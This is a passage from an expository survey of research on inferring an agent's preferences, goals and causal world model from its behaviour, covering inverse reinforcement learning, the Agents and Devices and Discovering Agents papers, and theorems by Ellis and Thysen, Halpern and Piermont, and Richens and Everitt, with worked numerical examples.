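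On this measure, they find that very mild errors in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the reward. For example, suppose the tenant's only decision is whether to heat the room at night, and she would leave the heater on 51 per cent of the time because she slightly prefers it. If an awkwardly placed switch reduces this to 49 per cent, an observer who assumes noisy rationality and doesn't know about the switch will infer that she prefers the cold. A change of two percentage points in the policy then produces an error of 1 in the reward, which is the maximum.

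Whether this would hurt her depends on why her choices are so even. If she hardly cares, the mistake does her little harm, and the measure exaggerates it by scaling up small rewards. If she cares a great deal but chooses very erratically, the mistake is as serious as the measure indicates.

Shah's experiment may look more encouraging because its score depended mostly on finding the best square, and an agent that eventually reaches that square reveals where it is despite its biases. The exact calculation earned at least 87.5 per cent for all the biased agents without noise, even though it assumed they were optimal. Skalse and Abate, by contrast, ask for a guarantee that covers every reward function the observer considers possible. They also cite work by Freedman and others, which found that a mistake about which options a person had can be catastrophic in some cases. For example, if the tenant's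 dial is stuck at 18 degrees, an observer who thinks she could have turned it down will draw the wrong conclusion from a warm room.

Later in 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treated the two problems together. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* studied agents whose preferences between options at two dates can reverse as the dates approach. Programs that infer rewards from such agents' behaviour had existed since at least 2015, but according to that paper, those it reviews lacked a formal account of how much of the reward they could identify.

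### Facts about people or choices by the observer

Better psychology or neuroscience could in principle confirm or correct these assumptions if they are empirical, but someone has to choose them if they are normative. Armstrong considers them normative because he treats preferences as an interpretation of the agent and not a fact about the world, as in the dispute with Kokotajlo. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he distinguishes Dennett's intentional stance, which is used to predict behaviour, from what he calls the preference stance, which is used to find out which preferences to satisfy. The theorem on simplicity shows that an interpretation can be good for one purpose and bad for the other.

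People seem to predict one another better when they assume sensible wishes and familiar weaknesses. Armstrong attributes this to an evolved "empathy machine" that uses a person's own goals and habits to model everyone else's. He compares such a model to explaining lightning as Thor's anger, which is easy for people to imagine but much more complex than electromagnetism.

The post answers an objection from a commenter called Veedrac, who held that his preference for a happy and meaningful life over one of agony is a fact about the world, and that anyone who denied it would be wrong. He compared a reward function to a temperature scale. A scale could give hotter things higher or lower numbers, and simplicity doesn't favour either, but this doesn't make heat subjective. In his view, Armstrong's proof concerns the arbitrary choice of scale. To apply it to people, Armstrong would have to extend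 it from mathematical functions to physical brains and explain why people seem to know which mental states are good.

Armstrong replied that an outside observer without human empathy would not attribute any specific set of preferences to people, and that it is enough for people to have preferences in a subjective sense. Veedrac then asked whether this would still be true if the observer fully understood conscious experience.

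The comparison with temperature shows what an empirical answer would require. Heat flows from hot things to cold ones whatever numbers anyone uses, so a physicist can determine which way a scale runs. Similarly, if liking something is a brain state that a scientist could recognise independently of what the person does, it could settle the sign of a reward function. That would favour Veedrac for simple cases such as pain. It would help less with the tenant's tiredness, which everyone can recognise, because the disagreement is over whether it should count as part of what she wants.

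Some of the assumptions combine both kinds of claim. Once people agree on what counts as a preference and a belief, psychologists can measure which changes faster. They can also test whether someone acts close to optimally, but only after deciding what that person is trying to achieve. Neither Armstrong nor Veedrac claims that the policy alone determines the answer, so the landlord's controller needs the assumptions whichever view is right.

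### What each assumption rules out

In the table, "yes" means that the assumption, if true, excludes the false solution. Rationality excludes swapped tags only when the swap makes the agent act against its own wishes. This happens for the tenant but not for the hockey players, whose behaviour makes sense under either tagging.

| Assumption | Zero reward | R_π | Reversed signs | Swapped tags | Conduits |
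|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rationality, one environment | No | No | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Noisy rationality, one environment | Yes | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Noisy rationality, two suitable environments with the same reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Preferences slower than beliefs | No | No | No | Yes | Only if they relay everything |
| Readable code, using α with a check for maximising | Yes | Unless the code has that form | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
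| Known rewards for some tasks, same planner for all | Yes | Not within a single new task | Yes | Yes | Yes |

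## Experiments that intervene on the agent, 2018–2023

An observer who assumes that preferences change slowly, or that an agent plans well, is also assuming that the system has preferences and plans. This is presumably true of the tenant but not of the six-tick box, and many machines lie somewhere in between. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers proposed several ways to tell whether a system has preferences and plans. The first uses only observations of the system and relies heavily on a prior. The later ones involve intervening on the agent or its surroundings and recording what changes.

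### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining the same behaviour, either as the output of a device that follows a rule for turning inputs into outputs, or as the actions of an agent that pursues a goal fairly well. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because its rule is a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers but its goal is simply to win. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way.

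Each kind of explanation gets a prior probability of one half. Let M_g be the average probability that the agents under consideration give to the observed actions, weighted by a prior over their goals, and let M_d be the same for the devices. By Bayes's rule,

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The four possible agents each take the best step towards a different balloon, except when they make an error. A device reacts only to its last move and what is in front of it. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible devices even without errors.

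For example, suppose the triangle takes ten steps along an empty corridor, with one balloon ahead and three behind. If all error rates are equally likely, an agent that wants the balloon ahead has a 1 in 11 chance of making no errors. It is one of four possible agents, so M_g is about 1/44. A device would have made the same one of four possible moves all ten times it met the same situation, so M_d is 1/286. The odds are therefore 6.5 to 1 in favour of an agent, a probability of 87 per cent.

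For longer paths the odds are often enormous. The ones below follow from the likelihoods and posteriors that Orseau and colleagues report:

| What the triangle does | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
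| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | At least 30 million to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

(The paper's figures for the wall-follower disagree with one another, and the table uses the lower one.)

When the odds are this large, giving the two classes equal prior probability matters far less than what each class contains. In a sixth case, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. The odds are about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device if agents can have only one goal, but about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent if the prior allows agents to change goals occasionally. The length of the list of goals also matters. If the corridor had ninety-nine balloons behind the triangle instead of three, M_g would fall to 1/1,100 and the probability of an agent to 21 per cent.

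Orseau and colleagues also describe a version that includes every computable device and every computable goal, with a simplicity prior over each. They note that any agent can then be rewritten as a device by adding an interpreter to its description. Rewriting a device as an agent also adds little length, because R_π gives it the goal of doing what it already does. The wall-follower, for example, becomes an agent whose goal is to turn at walls. Neither description can be much longer than the other, so whether the system is classed as an agent or a device depends on the constants that already caused problems for planners and rewards.

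Penalising running time may instead make everything look like an agent, because the penalty counts the calculations a device makes but not an agent's planning. The paper suggests compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of a goal. This may be sensible, but it means adjusting the prior by hand until the classifications look right.

Observation alone also can't distinguish an agent from an object that happens to have the same effect, whatever prior is used. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as an agent trying to stop it would. Showing that the rock isn't trying requires widening the pipe and seeing that the rock doesn't adjust.

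### Forcing a move

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) uses a small experiment to show how much an intervention can add to observation. Two simulated agents, one blue and one red, stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One leads by choosing a direction at random, and the other usually copies it. The analyst has to work out which one leads.

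The two causal models, blue → red and red → blue, each have a prior probability of one half. Each has one arrow, so counting arrows doesn't favour either. They are also Markov equivalent. If the follower matches the leader 90 per cent of the time, both models imply that the agents go left together in 45 per cent of turns, right together in 45 per cent, and in different directions in the remaining 10 per cent. The probability that blue leads therefore stays at 0.5 however long the analyst watches.

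Now the analyst forces red to step left. If red is the leader, blue will probably copy it, so blue steps left with probability 0.9. If blue is the leader, red's move makes no difference to it, and blue steps left with probability 0.5. Suppose blue does step left. Then

P(blue leads) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.36

If blue steps right instead, the 0.9 becomes 0.1 and the answer is about 0.83. Déletang and colleagues report 0.361 and 0.823, using probabilities estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. (Their description of the follower, which takes a random action a tenth of the time, would imply a match rate of 95 per cent, but their results fit a rate of about 90.)

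A single forced move is weak evidence, but the evidence adds up over repeated moves. If blue copied ten forced moves in a row, the odds that red leads would be 1.8^10, or more than 350 to 1. The analyst's list of models must still include the right ones. If both agents were following a signal that the analyst couldn't see, forcing red would have no effect on blue, just as if blue were the leader. Telling these two cases apart would require forcing blue as well, for the same reason that the observer of the six-tick box had to jam both counters.

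In another experiment, Déletang and colleagues compared two agents, one with an internal memory and one without. Each agent saw a floor tile that showed which end of a T-shaped maze held a reward, then walked up a wide corridor to the junction. Both went to the correct end at least 97 per cent of the time. When the researchers pushed each agent across to the opposite wall on its way up the corridor, the agent with a memory still chose correctly 99.6 per cent of the time. The agent without one chose correctly 11 per cent of the time after one type of tile and less than 1 per cent after the other, because it had been using its position in the corridor to keep track of the reward. An observer who preferred the smallest machine that fits the behaviour would have concluded from the undisturbed runs that neither agent had a memory.

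### Which questions are enough

A modest number of experiments can fully reveal how an agent's actions work if the setting is simple enough. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) considers an agent that doesn't change over time, whose actions always have the same results, and whose situation is fully visible. The user supplies a vocabulary of conditions, such as "the truck is at the depot", and the agent supplies the names of its actions. The task is to learn which conditions each action requires and which it changes.

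Verma and Srivastava prove that a program can learn a model with all the causal relationships in the agent's true model, and no others, by asking the agent only one type of question. The program gives the agent a starting state and a plan, then asks how many steps of the plan the agent can carry out and what state it ends up in. The agent only has to run the plan in a simulator and report the result. The questions work as interventions because the program chooses both the starting state and the actions.

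Suppose a delivery robot has only ever driven from blue depots. A program that learns from its records may adopt the rule that the robot can drive only from blue depots, because the records are consistent with this rule. A program that can query the robot describes a depot of another colour and instructs the robot to drive. The robot does so, which shows that the colour is irrelevant.

In tests on ten standard planning problems, the program needed 17 questions for the smallest, which had five conditions and three actions, and 535 for one with a hundred conditions and ten actions. An action may require a condition, forbid it or ignore it, and may then make it true, make it false or leave it alone. That gives nine possibilities for each of the fifteen pairs of action and condition in the smallest problem, so there could be as many as 200 trillion models. The program doesn't need a simplicity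 prior to choose among them, because the answers eliminate all the wrong ones.

A second type of question asks which condition was missing when an action failed. Two questions per action would then be enough, but the agent would have to know its own requirements or try the action in every possible state.

The resulting model describes only what an agent can do, and the landlord wants to know much more. It might show that the tenant can turn off the heater when she is in the bedroom, and that the room then cools. It would not show whether she wants the room to cool, because the questioner chooses the plans.

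### Mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues use interventions to look for goals. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A gardener who waters less after moving to a clay bed fits this definition, but a rock does not.

The definition can be expressed in a causal graph by giving each ordinary variable V a *mechanism variable*, Ṽ, which determines how V depends on its parents. In the garden, moisture is an ordinary variable, and its mechanism is how the soil takes up water. Wetting the soil by hand one morning changes the moisture but not the mechanism. Replacing the soil changes the mechanism. If the gardener learns of the new soil and adopts a different watering rule, the graph has an arrow from the mechanism for moisture to the mechanism for watering.

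An intervention on a mechanism lasts for many rounds so that the agent can find out about the change and adapt its rule. The experimenter records the new rule after the agent has settled into it. An intervention on an ordinary variable affects only one round, so the agent has no chance to adapt.

Most methods of causal discovery assume that there are no arrows between mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for an agent's decision rule and for anything that matters to that rule. The heater for which the razors gave the wrong answer is an example. If better insulation reduced the weather's effect on the room from 6 to 4.5, the engineer would change the heater's setting from 2 to 1.5. An experimenter who changed the insulation would see the setting change too, and would learn that somebody had chosen the setting for its effect on the room's temperature.

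### Finding the decision and the goal

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the squares are icy, so its final position (X) is the chosen square 75 per cent of the time and the opposite one otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left, and U records whether the mouse gets it. The ordinary graph is D → X → U.

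Going right gives the mouse a 70 per cent chance of cheese, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The table shows how that chance changes when an experimenter alters the ice or the placement of the cheese.

| Set-up | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance if it goes left | What the mouse does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 30% | Goes right |
| Ice reverses 75% of moves | 30% | 70% | Goes left |
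| Cheese is on the left 90% of the time | 30% | 70% | Goes left |
| A coin toss decides whether it gets cheese | 50% | 50% | Ignores changes in the ice |
| Experimenter always puts it on the right | 90% or 10%, depending on the cheese | The same | Ignores changes in the cheese |

To find arrows, the first algorithm fixes every variable and mechanism except two, varies one of these and checks whether the other responds. Because it relies on interventions, it doesn't need to assume faithfulness. For the mouse, it finds that the rule for choosing a direction, D̃, responds to the ice, X̃, and to where the cheese is placed, Ũ.

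The algorithm then tests whether each arrow between mechanisms is *terminal*. An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W no longer affects anything else, and if Ṽ stops responding when V no longer affects anything. The first condition distinguishes what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means, and the second distinguishes a response that has a purpose from one that would happen anyway.

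The arrow from the ice fails the first condition because the mouse stops responding to the ice when a coin toss, rather than its position, decides whether it gets the cheese. The arrow from the cheese passes both conditions. It passes the first because U has no further effects to remove, and the second because the mouse stops responding to where the cheese is placed when its choice no longer affects where it ends up.

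A second algorithm uses these results to label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. In the mouse example, direction is the decision, cheese is the utility and position is a chance variable. Terminal arrows also show which decisions and utilities belong to the same agent.

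### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct graph, with the correct tags, under five assumptions:

- Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. The causal paths from decisions to utilities link everything that belongs to one agent, and do not link it to anything that belongs to another.
- Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent responds with the best possible policy for its utility.
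- An agent that has several equally good policies always chooses among them in the same order.
- Only the mechanisms of decisions receive terminal arrows.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

The first assumption excludes some cases of practical interest. If a person and a robot both act on the person's utility, the algorithm treats them as a single agent. It would therefore fail to distinguish the tenant from a controller that had exactly her utility. The algorithm can also miss an agent. If one agent's choice affects only a second agent's utility, and the second agent's choice affects the first agent's utility, the first can influence its own utility only through how the second responds to its policy. The algorithm then classifies the first agent's decision as chance.

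The second assumption is again full rationality, but in a stronger form, because the agent must also respond perfectly to every change the experimenter makes.

### Tags without a simplicity prior

The method recovers a tagged graph without using a simplicity prior. Unlike "beliefs" and "preferences" in Armstrong's desired graph, "decision" and "utility" are defined in terms of responses, so an experiment can show which variable is which. But the method has only these two tags and none for "beliefs". An agent that adapts to its world presumably has some information about how it works, but the algorithm doesn't search for where the agent stores that information.

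This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. If the tenant would act differently after learning that the heater had changed, that response is already part of her full policy. The indifferent planner would respond the same way, and the algorithm would give it the same tags. Under the definition, such a system is an agent with the utility in question, whatever happens inside it. Anyone who thinks that wanting something involves more than this has to rely on the assumption of rationality.

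The tags also leave out the sign of the utility. A mouse that tried to avoid cheese would turn round in the same experiments as one that tried to get it, so both produce the same arrows. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) makes a similar point with two agents, one that wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and one that wants as few as possible. It treats a utility as a function of the variables instead of as one of them, so whether something counts as an agent depends on the chosen function and standard of rationality.

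An experiment on the tenant could still be useful. Suppose the landlord rewires the heater so that "on" cools the bedroom, and tells her. If she leaves it on in the evening because she likes warm nights, she will start to turn it off. If she has only been too tired to get up, she will probably keep leaving it on. Watching her ordinary routine could not distinguish these explanations. In the second case, the landlord would learn that her habit isn't evidence that she likes warmth. But her tiredness violates the second assumption, so the algorithm would find no sign that the evening setting was a decision about temperature. It therefore would not discover that she prefers to sleep in the cold.

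The definition also has some unexpected consequences. An ordinary thermostat would keep switching in the same way if its heater were replaced with a cooler, so by itself it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because it no longer adapts. AlphaGo's network, which Orseau and colleagues give as an example of a system that is very natural to describe as an agent, would therefore not be one on its own.

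MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that this approach gives only a yes-or-no answer and needs someone to label the mechanism variables by hand. Their alternative measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility. For a single choice among n actions, the measure is

max over β of E[log P_β(action)] + log n

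where P_β is the noisily rational policy for that utility. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions. The measure gives the same scores to mice that move away from the cheese equally often, which MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. It can be made negative for such mice, but only by stipulating that doing worse than chance counts as negative.

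### Who chooses the variables

All of these methods start from a list of variables that someone has drawn up. For *Discovering Agents*, the list can change which variable is the decision and which is the goal. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint that determines how a thermometer is built, which in turn determines whether its readings are correct:

| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
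|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

They regard all three answers as reasonable, since each describes the same designer in more or less detail. The third would still mislead someone trying to learn the designer's goal. A designer who found that the thermometer gave false readings would change the blueprint, but in a graph without correctness, the thermometer appears to be the goal.

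*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) goes further, arguing that whether a system is an agent can depend on an observer's choice of variables and on three other choices: where the system's boundary lies, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. For example, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on whether its designers are inside the boundary.

Someone also has to supply the division into ordinary variables and mechanisms. In a comment on Kenton's 2022 forum post, also called *Discovering Agents*, Ryan Carey said that the definition works well when the variables are already neatly divided. The division is obvious for the mouse because the experimenter built the maze, but dividing up a person's brain would require knowing which parts set the rule for a choice and which parts carry it out. That is close to the white-box knowledge that the observer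 lacks.

The experiments also require more resources when the list of variables is long. When a reader raised this, Kenton suggested merging variables to shorten the list. He expected merging would not usually affect whether the method found any agents at all, but had no results to confirm this.

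## Recovering the causal model an agent acts on, 2021–2026

An experiment that identifies an agent's decisions and goals does not show what the agent believes about the world. Since 2021, economists and computer scientists have worked out when choices reveal the causal model an agent acts on, such as a gardener's model of how water affects her seedlings. This model is defined by what the agent's choices imply, so two agents with very different internal wiring can act on the same one.

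These results all rely on the assumption that the agent chooses competently, rather than on a simplicity prior. Most also assume that the observer knows what the agent wants.

### Two doctors with the same data

Ellis and Thysen (2021), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, study people who use a causal graph to predict the effects of their actions from data. In their main example, a doctor chooses between two treatments for Alzheimer's disease. Treatment a almost always leaves patients free of plaque, a protein deposit in the brain, and treatment b almost never does. The doctor also has records of tangles, which are clumps of a different protein. This simulated dataset shows how many patients were healthy:

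| | Without tangles | With tangles | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without plaque | 18 of 30 | 2 of 10 | 20 of 40 |
| With plaque | 7 of 10 | 9 of 30 | 16 of 40 |

If the doctor thinks tangles result from the treatment, she compares everyone without plaque to everyone with it. She predicts 50 per cent of patients will be healthy on treatment a and 40 per cent on treatment b, so she prescribes a. If she thinks the tangles came first and influenced which treatment patients received, she adjusts for them. Half of all patients have tangles, so she predicts 40 per cent for treatment a, the average of 60 and 20, and 50 per cent for treatment b, the average of 70 and 30. She then prescribes b. We can therefore infer from her prescription which causal graph she believes, even though both graphs fit any dataset equally well.

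An analyst who can vary the data an agent sees can learn much more. If the agent is indifferent between the treatments whenever plaque is unrelated to everything else in the data, however strongly the other variables are correlated, she must believe that treatment affects health only through plaque. Ellis and Thysen prove that a finite number of carefully constructed datasets is enough to recover the outcome the agent cares about, the confounders, and the shortest causal chains that lead to the outcome from her action or from a confounder. The confounders are the variables that she thinks affected both past treatments and something further along the path to the outcome.

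An agent's choices may not reveal the longer causal chains she believes in. A doctor who thinks that plaque harms health directly makes the same choices as one who thinks that part of the harm comes from tangles that the plaque causes, because both use the overall relationship between plaque and health. Ellis and Thysen call this a version of Occam's razor, since only the simplest chains affect her choices. But she may still believe the more complex graph. An analyst who chose the graph with fewer arrows would predict her use of these treatments correctly and could still be wrong about what she would do with a drug that acted on tangles alone.

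The theorem also depends on several assumptions about the doctor. She has a single graph, which she never revises in response to data, and she most often chooses the treatment with the best predicted result. She cares about one outcome and prefers more of it to less. Her graph has no colliders whose two causes are unconnected, which rules out the garden's graph, valve → moisture ← rain. Ellis and Thysen say their approach extends to such graphs but becomes tedious.

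They also consider people whose own choices generate the data. Suppose a firm believes that only education affects productivity, when in fact the two are correlated only among majority workers. The more majority workers the firm hires, the more valuable education appears in its records, which may reinforce its hiring policy. An analyst can still test whether the firm is acting on a fixed causal graph, but must account for this feedback.

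### Preferences between interventions

The observer can also offer the agent a choice of interventions without changing the data, as Halpern and Piermont (2024) propose in *Subjective Causality*. These interventions can be conditional, such as "if it rained last night, do nothing; otherwise, open the valve".

Suppose the gardener is indifferent between having someone open the valve and having someone open it and also make sure that the soil is wet. She presumably expects the open valve to wet the soil anyway. If a is a complete description of the situation and ~ stands for indifference, this is

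if a then do[valve open, soil wet] ~ if a then do[valve open]

Halpern and Piermont prove that someone's preferences fit a causal model, together with a probability for each external circumstance and a utility for each outcome, if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

- Cancellation: if two lists of actions contain the same interventions, equally often, in every situation, the person cannot like each action on one list at least as much as its counterpart on the other and like one of them more.
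- Model uniqueness: the person may be unsure about external circumstances, such as the rain, but not about how the world works.
- Definiteness: after any intervention, every other variable has at least one value that the person would be indifferent to having someone set by hand.
- Centeredness: setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing else.
- Recursivity: the causal graph has no loops.

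The causal model may still not be unique. If the gardener doesn't care whether the soil is wet, and thinks that it affects nothing she does care about, she will be indifferent to having someone wet or dry it. Her preferences then give no evidence of what she thinks the valve does to the soil. Halpern and Piermont show that the model is unique, for circumstances she considers possible, exactly when a stronger form of definiteness holds, which requires each variable to have only one value that she would be indifferent to having someone set.

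The theorem assumes that the person can rank every conditional intervention, which is demanding. Rain, valve and moisture each take two values, so there are eight possible situations. Someone can set the valve either way or leave it alone, and do the same for the soil moisture, so there are nine possible interventions. There are therefore 9⁸, or about 43 million, plans that assign an intervention to each situation.

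Halpern and Piermont recover a utility function as well as a causal model because they treat choices as expressions of preference. The causal model depends less on this assumption than the utility function does. If someone always chose the option they liked less, their choices would reverse every strict preference but preserve every indifference. An observer who treated those choices as expressions of preference would infer the right causal model but a utility function with the opposite sign.

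### Agents that cope with change

Observers can seldom ask an agent to rank millions of plans, but they may be able to see how it responds when its surroundings change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that if an agent makes the best decision after every one of a large family of interventions, its policy determines the causal graph of its environment and the probabilities that go with it. The theorem has five main conditions:

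- The observer knows which variables make up the environment and how the agent's utility depends on them.
- The agent makes a single decision, which does not alter any of the variables that affect its utility.
- No one decision is best in every possible environment.
- The agent knows which intervention is in force and responds with the best policy for it. The family includes every *local* intervention, which changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing it or flipping it. It also includes random mixtures of these, and hiding some of the agent's observations.
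- The environment is not one of a set of exceptions that have probability zero if its parameters come from any smooth distribution.

One exception is an environment where a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average. The agent has no reason to respond to such a variable, so its behaviour cannot reveal the variable. A cancellation like the heater's need not cause the same problem, because the agent must also decide well when someone holds the heater's output fixed and changes the weather. The recovered graph leaves out anything that doesn't affect the agent's utility, either directly or through what the agent observes.

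The second condition rules out the tenant and also the gardener, whose decision changes the moisture of the soil and so the growth of the seedlings. It allows tasks such as classifying images, where the answer doesn't affect the image. Richens and Everitt expected their results to extend further, since this condition mainly simplifies the proofs. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, calls the condition a significant restriction and reports an extension, developed with Mohan, to decisions that affect the environment. One of Ceriscioli's examples is a sprinkler controller whose utility rewards a moist lawn and penalises wasted water.

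The theorem can determine the direction of an arrow when the razors for causal graphs cannot. Suppose a disease causes a symptom, and an agent has to diagnose the disease. Ordinary records fit "disease → symptom" and "symptom → disease" equally well. If a new drug suppresses the symptom without curing anyone, an agent with the second graph will diagnose too few cases. An agent that copes with every such change must therefore have the right direction, so no training method can produce one from ordinary records without adding assumptions that determine the direction.

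Richens and Everitt also prove that, conversely, anyone with the right causal model can work out the best decision after any of these interventions. An approximately right model is enough for nearly optimal decisions.

### The switching-point method

The proof recovers the model by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two treatments when a hidden cause determines which of them works. Suppose a doctor wants only to cure her patients and believes that the chances of a cure are as follows:

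| | Hidden cause is 1 | Hidden cause is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Treatment B | 0.3 | 0.7 |

(To satisfy the second condition, the variables are whether A would work for the patient and whether B would work. Her decision selects one of these but changes neither.)

An experimenter sets the hidden cause to 1 with probability α and tells her the value of α. Treatment A then cures with probability 0.9α + 0.2(1 − α), and treatment B with probability 0.3α + 0.7(1 − α). The two are equal when

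0.6α = 0.5(1 − α)

so she prescribes B when α is below 5/11, or about 0.45, and A when it is above.

The observer sees only the switch. If a₁ and a₀ are A's chances of a cure when the hidden cause is 1 and 0, and b₁ and b₀ are B's, a switch at 5/11 shows that

(a₁ − b₁) / (b₀ − a₀) = 6/5

This is one equation with four unknowns. The doctor would switch at the same point if she thought that B cured half of all patients regardless of the hidden cause, and that A cured 62 per cent when the hidden cause was 1 and 40 per cent when it was 0.

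Further interventions supply the missing equations. The experimenter can fix the hidden cause and make one treatment work with a known probability β, which the doctor also knows. She will switch when β equals the chance that she assigns to the other treatment:

| Hidden cause | Treatment the experimenter controls | She switches at | What this reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to 1 | B | β = 0.9 | a₁ |
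| Set to 0 | B | β = 0.2 | a₀ |
| Set to 1 | A | β = 0.3 | b₁ |
| Set to 0 | A | β = 0.7 | b₀ |
| Left alone | B | β = 0.41 | How common the hidden cause is |

In the last row, she must think that A cures 41 per cent of patients overall. Since 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.41, she believes that the hidden cause equals 1 for 30 per cent of them.

The same experiments also reveal the arrows in the doctor's causal model. With everything else fixed, changing the hidden cause from 0 to 1 raises A's inferred success rate from 0.2 to 0.9, so the model has an arrow from the hidden cause to whether A works. Richens and Everitt start with the variables that directly affect the utility, find their causes this way, and then work backwards to the causes of those causes.

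Their general method uses a standard comparison. With probability q, the experimenter carries out the intervention of interest, and otherwise carries out one that fixes every variable. Let Δ be the unknown advantage of one decision over another under the first intervention, and k its advantage when every variable is fixed, which the observer can calculate from the utility function. If k has the opposite sign to Δ, the agent switches where

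qΔ + (1 − q)k = 0

For example, suppose the intervention of interest sets the hidden cause to 1 and makes B fail, so Δ is A's chance of a cure. The alternative makes A fail and B work, so k is −1. The doctor switches at q = 10/19, which again gives Δ = 0.9.

These calculations work even if the doctor is wrong. If she wrongly believed that A cured 80 per cent of patients when the hidden cause was 1, she would switch at β = 0.8, and the observer would learn her false belief. The theorem concerns the real environment only because it assumes that her decisions are optimal for that environment.

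Richens and Everitt describe such an agent as having learned a causal model, meaning that its policy carries the same information as the model, whatever form that information takes. A huge table listing the right decision for every intervention would qualify. Levine notes that their theorem does not establish how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. The theorem is still stronger than the "good regulator" theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), which people often cite as proof that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. As Richens and Everitt point out, Conant and Ashby's theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that function could be trivial.

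### Imperfect agents and limited evidence

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider an agent whose regret, or shortfall from the best policy, is at most δ after every intervention. The observer can then recover approximate probabilities P′ that satisfy

|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ)

for every variable and every combination of its parents' values. The bound γ(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph may lack some of the weaker arrows.

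Suppose the doctor's choices can give a chance of a cure up to 0.02 below the best available. If she always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, she may switch from A to B anywhere between β = 0.88 and β = 0.92 instead of at exactly 0.9. The observer's estimate of a₁ is then off by at most 0.02. If the hidden cause changed A's success rate by less than 0.04, the switching ranges for its two settings would overlap and the observer could miss the arrow.

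Random choices make this harder. At β = 0.86, A is better by 0.04, so the doctor could prescribe B half of the time and still have an average shortfall of only 0.02. The theorem assumes the observer can learn her exact probability of choosing B under as many interventions as they like. In practice, each experiment may produce only one prescription, and it takes hundreds of prescriptions to tell a probability of 50 per cent from 55 per cent.

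Levine lists the finite-sample version as an open problem. The problem is to find how many experiments, each yielding a single sampled action, are needed to determine the graph and estimate the probabilities to within a chosen error η, and how that number depends on the agent's regret. Levine suggests starting with two-variable environments, where one can calculate exactly which models are consistent with the agent's behaviour.

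### Agents that pursue long goals

Levine describes a companion theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) about agents that can achieve many different multi-step goals. If an agent generalises across a large enough family of such goals, its policy determines the environment's transition probabilities (the chances that each action leads from one state to another). For goals that chain n sub-goals together, the error in each probability is of order 1/√n. Levine adds that this holds even for agents that usually fail.

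Longer goals can reveal more. Suppose, for example, that a robot's push opens a stiff door 30 per cent of the time. An observer asks the robot to choose between two goals, either that the door opens at most k times in n pushes or that it opens more than k times. A competent robot chooses the more likely goal, so its choice changes when k is close to 0.3n. The observer can work out the 30 per cent from that value of k.

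An imperfect robot may choose badly when the two goals are about equally likely, which happens when k is within the normal range of chance variation. That range is about 4.6 openings either side of 30 for 100 pushes, and about 46 either side of 3,000 for 10,000 pushes. As a share of all pushes, it falls from about 4.6 percentage points to 0.46, so making the task a hundred times longer makes the error about ten times smaller.

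The observer again relies on knowing the robot's goals, in this case because they assigned them.

### Predicting behaviour in unseen circumstances

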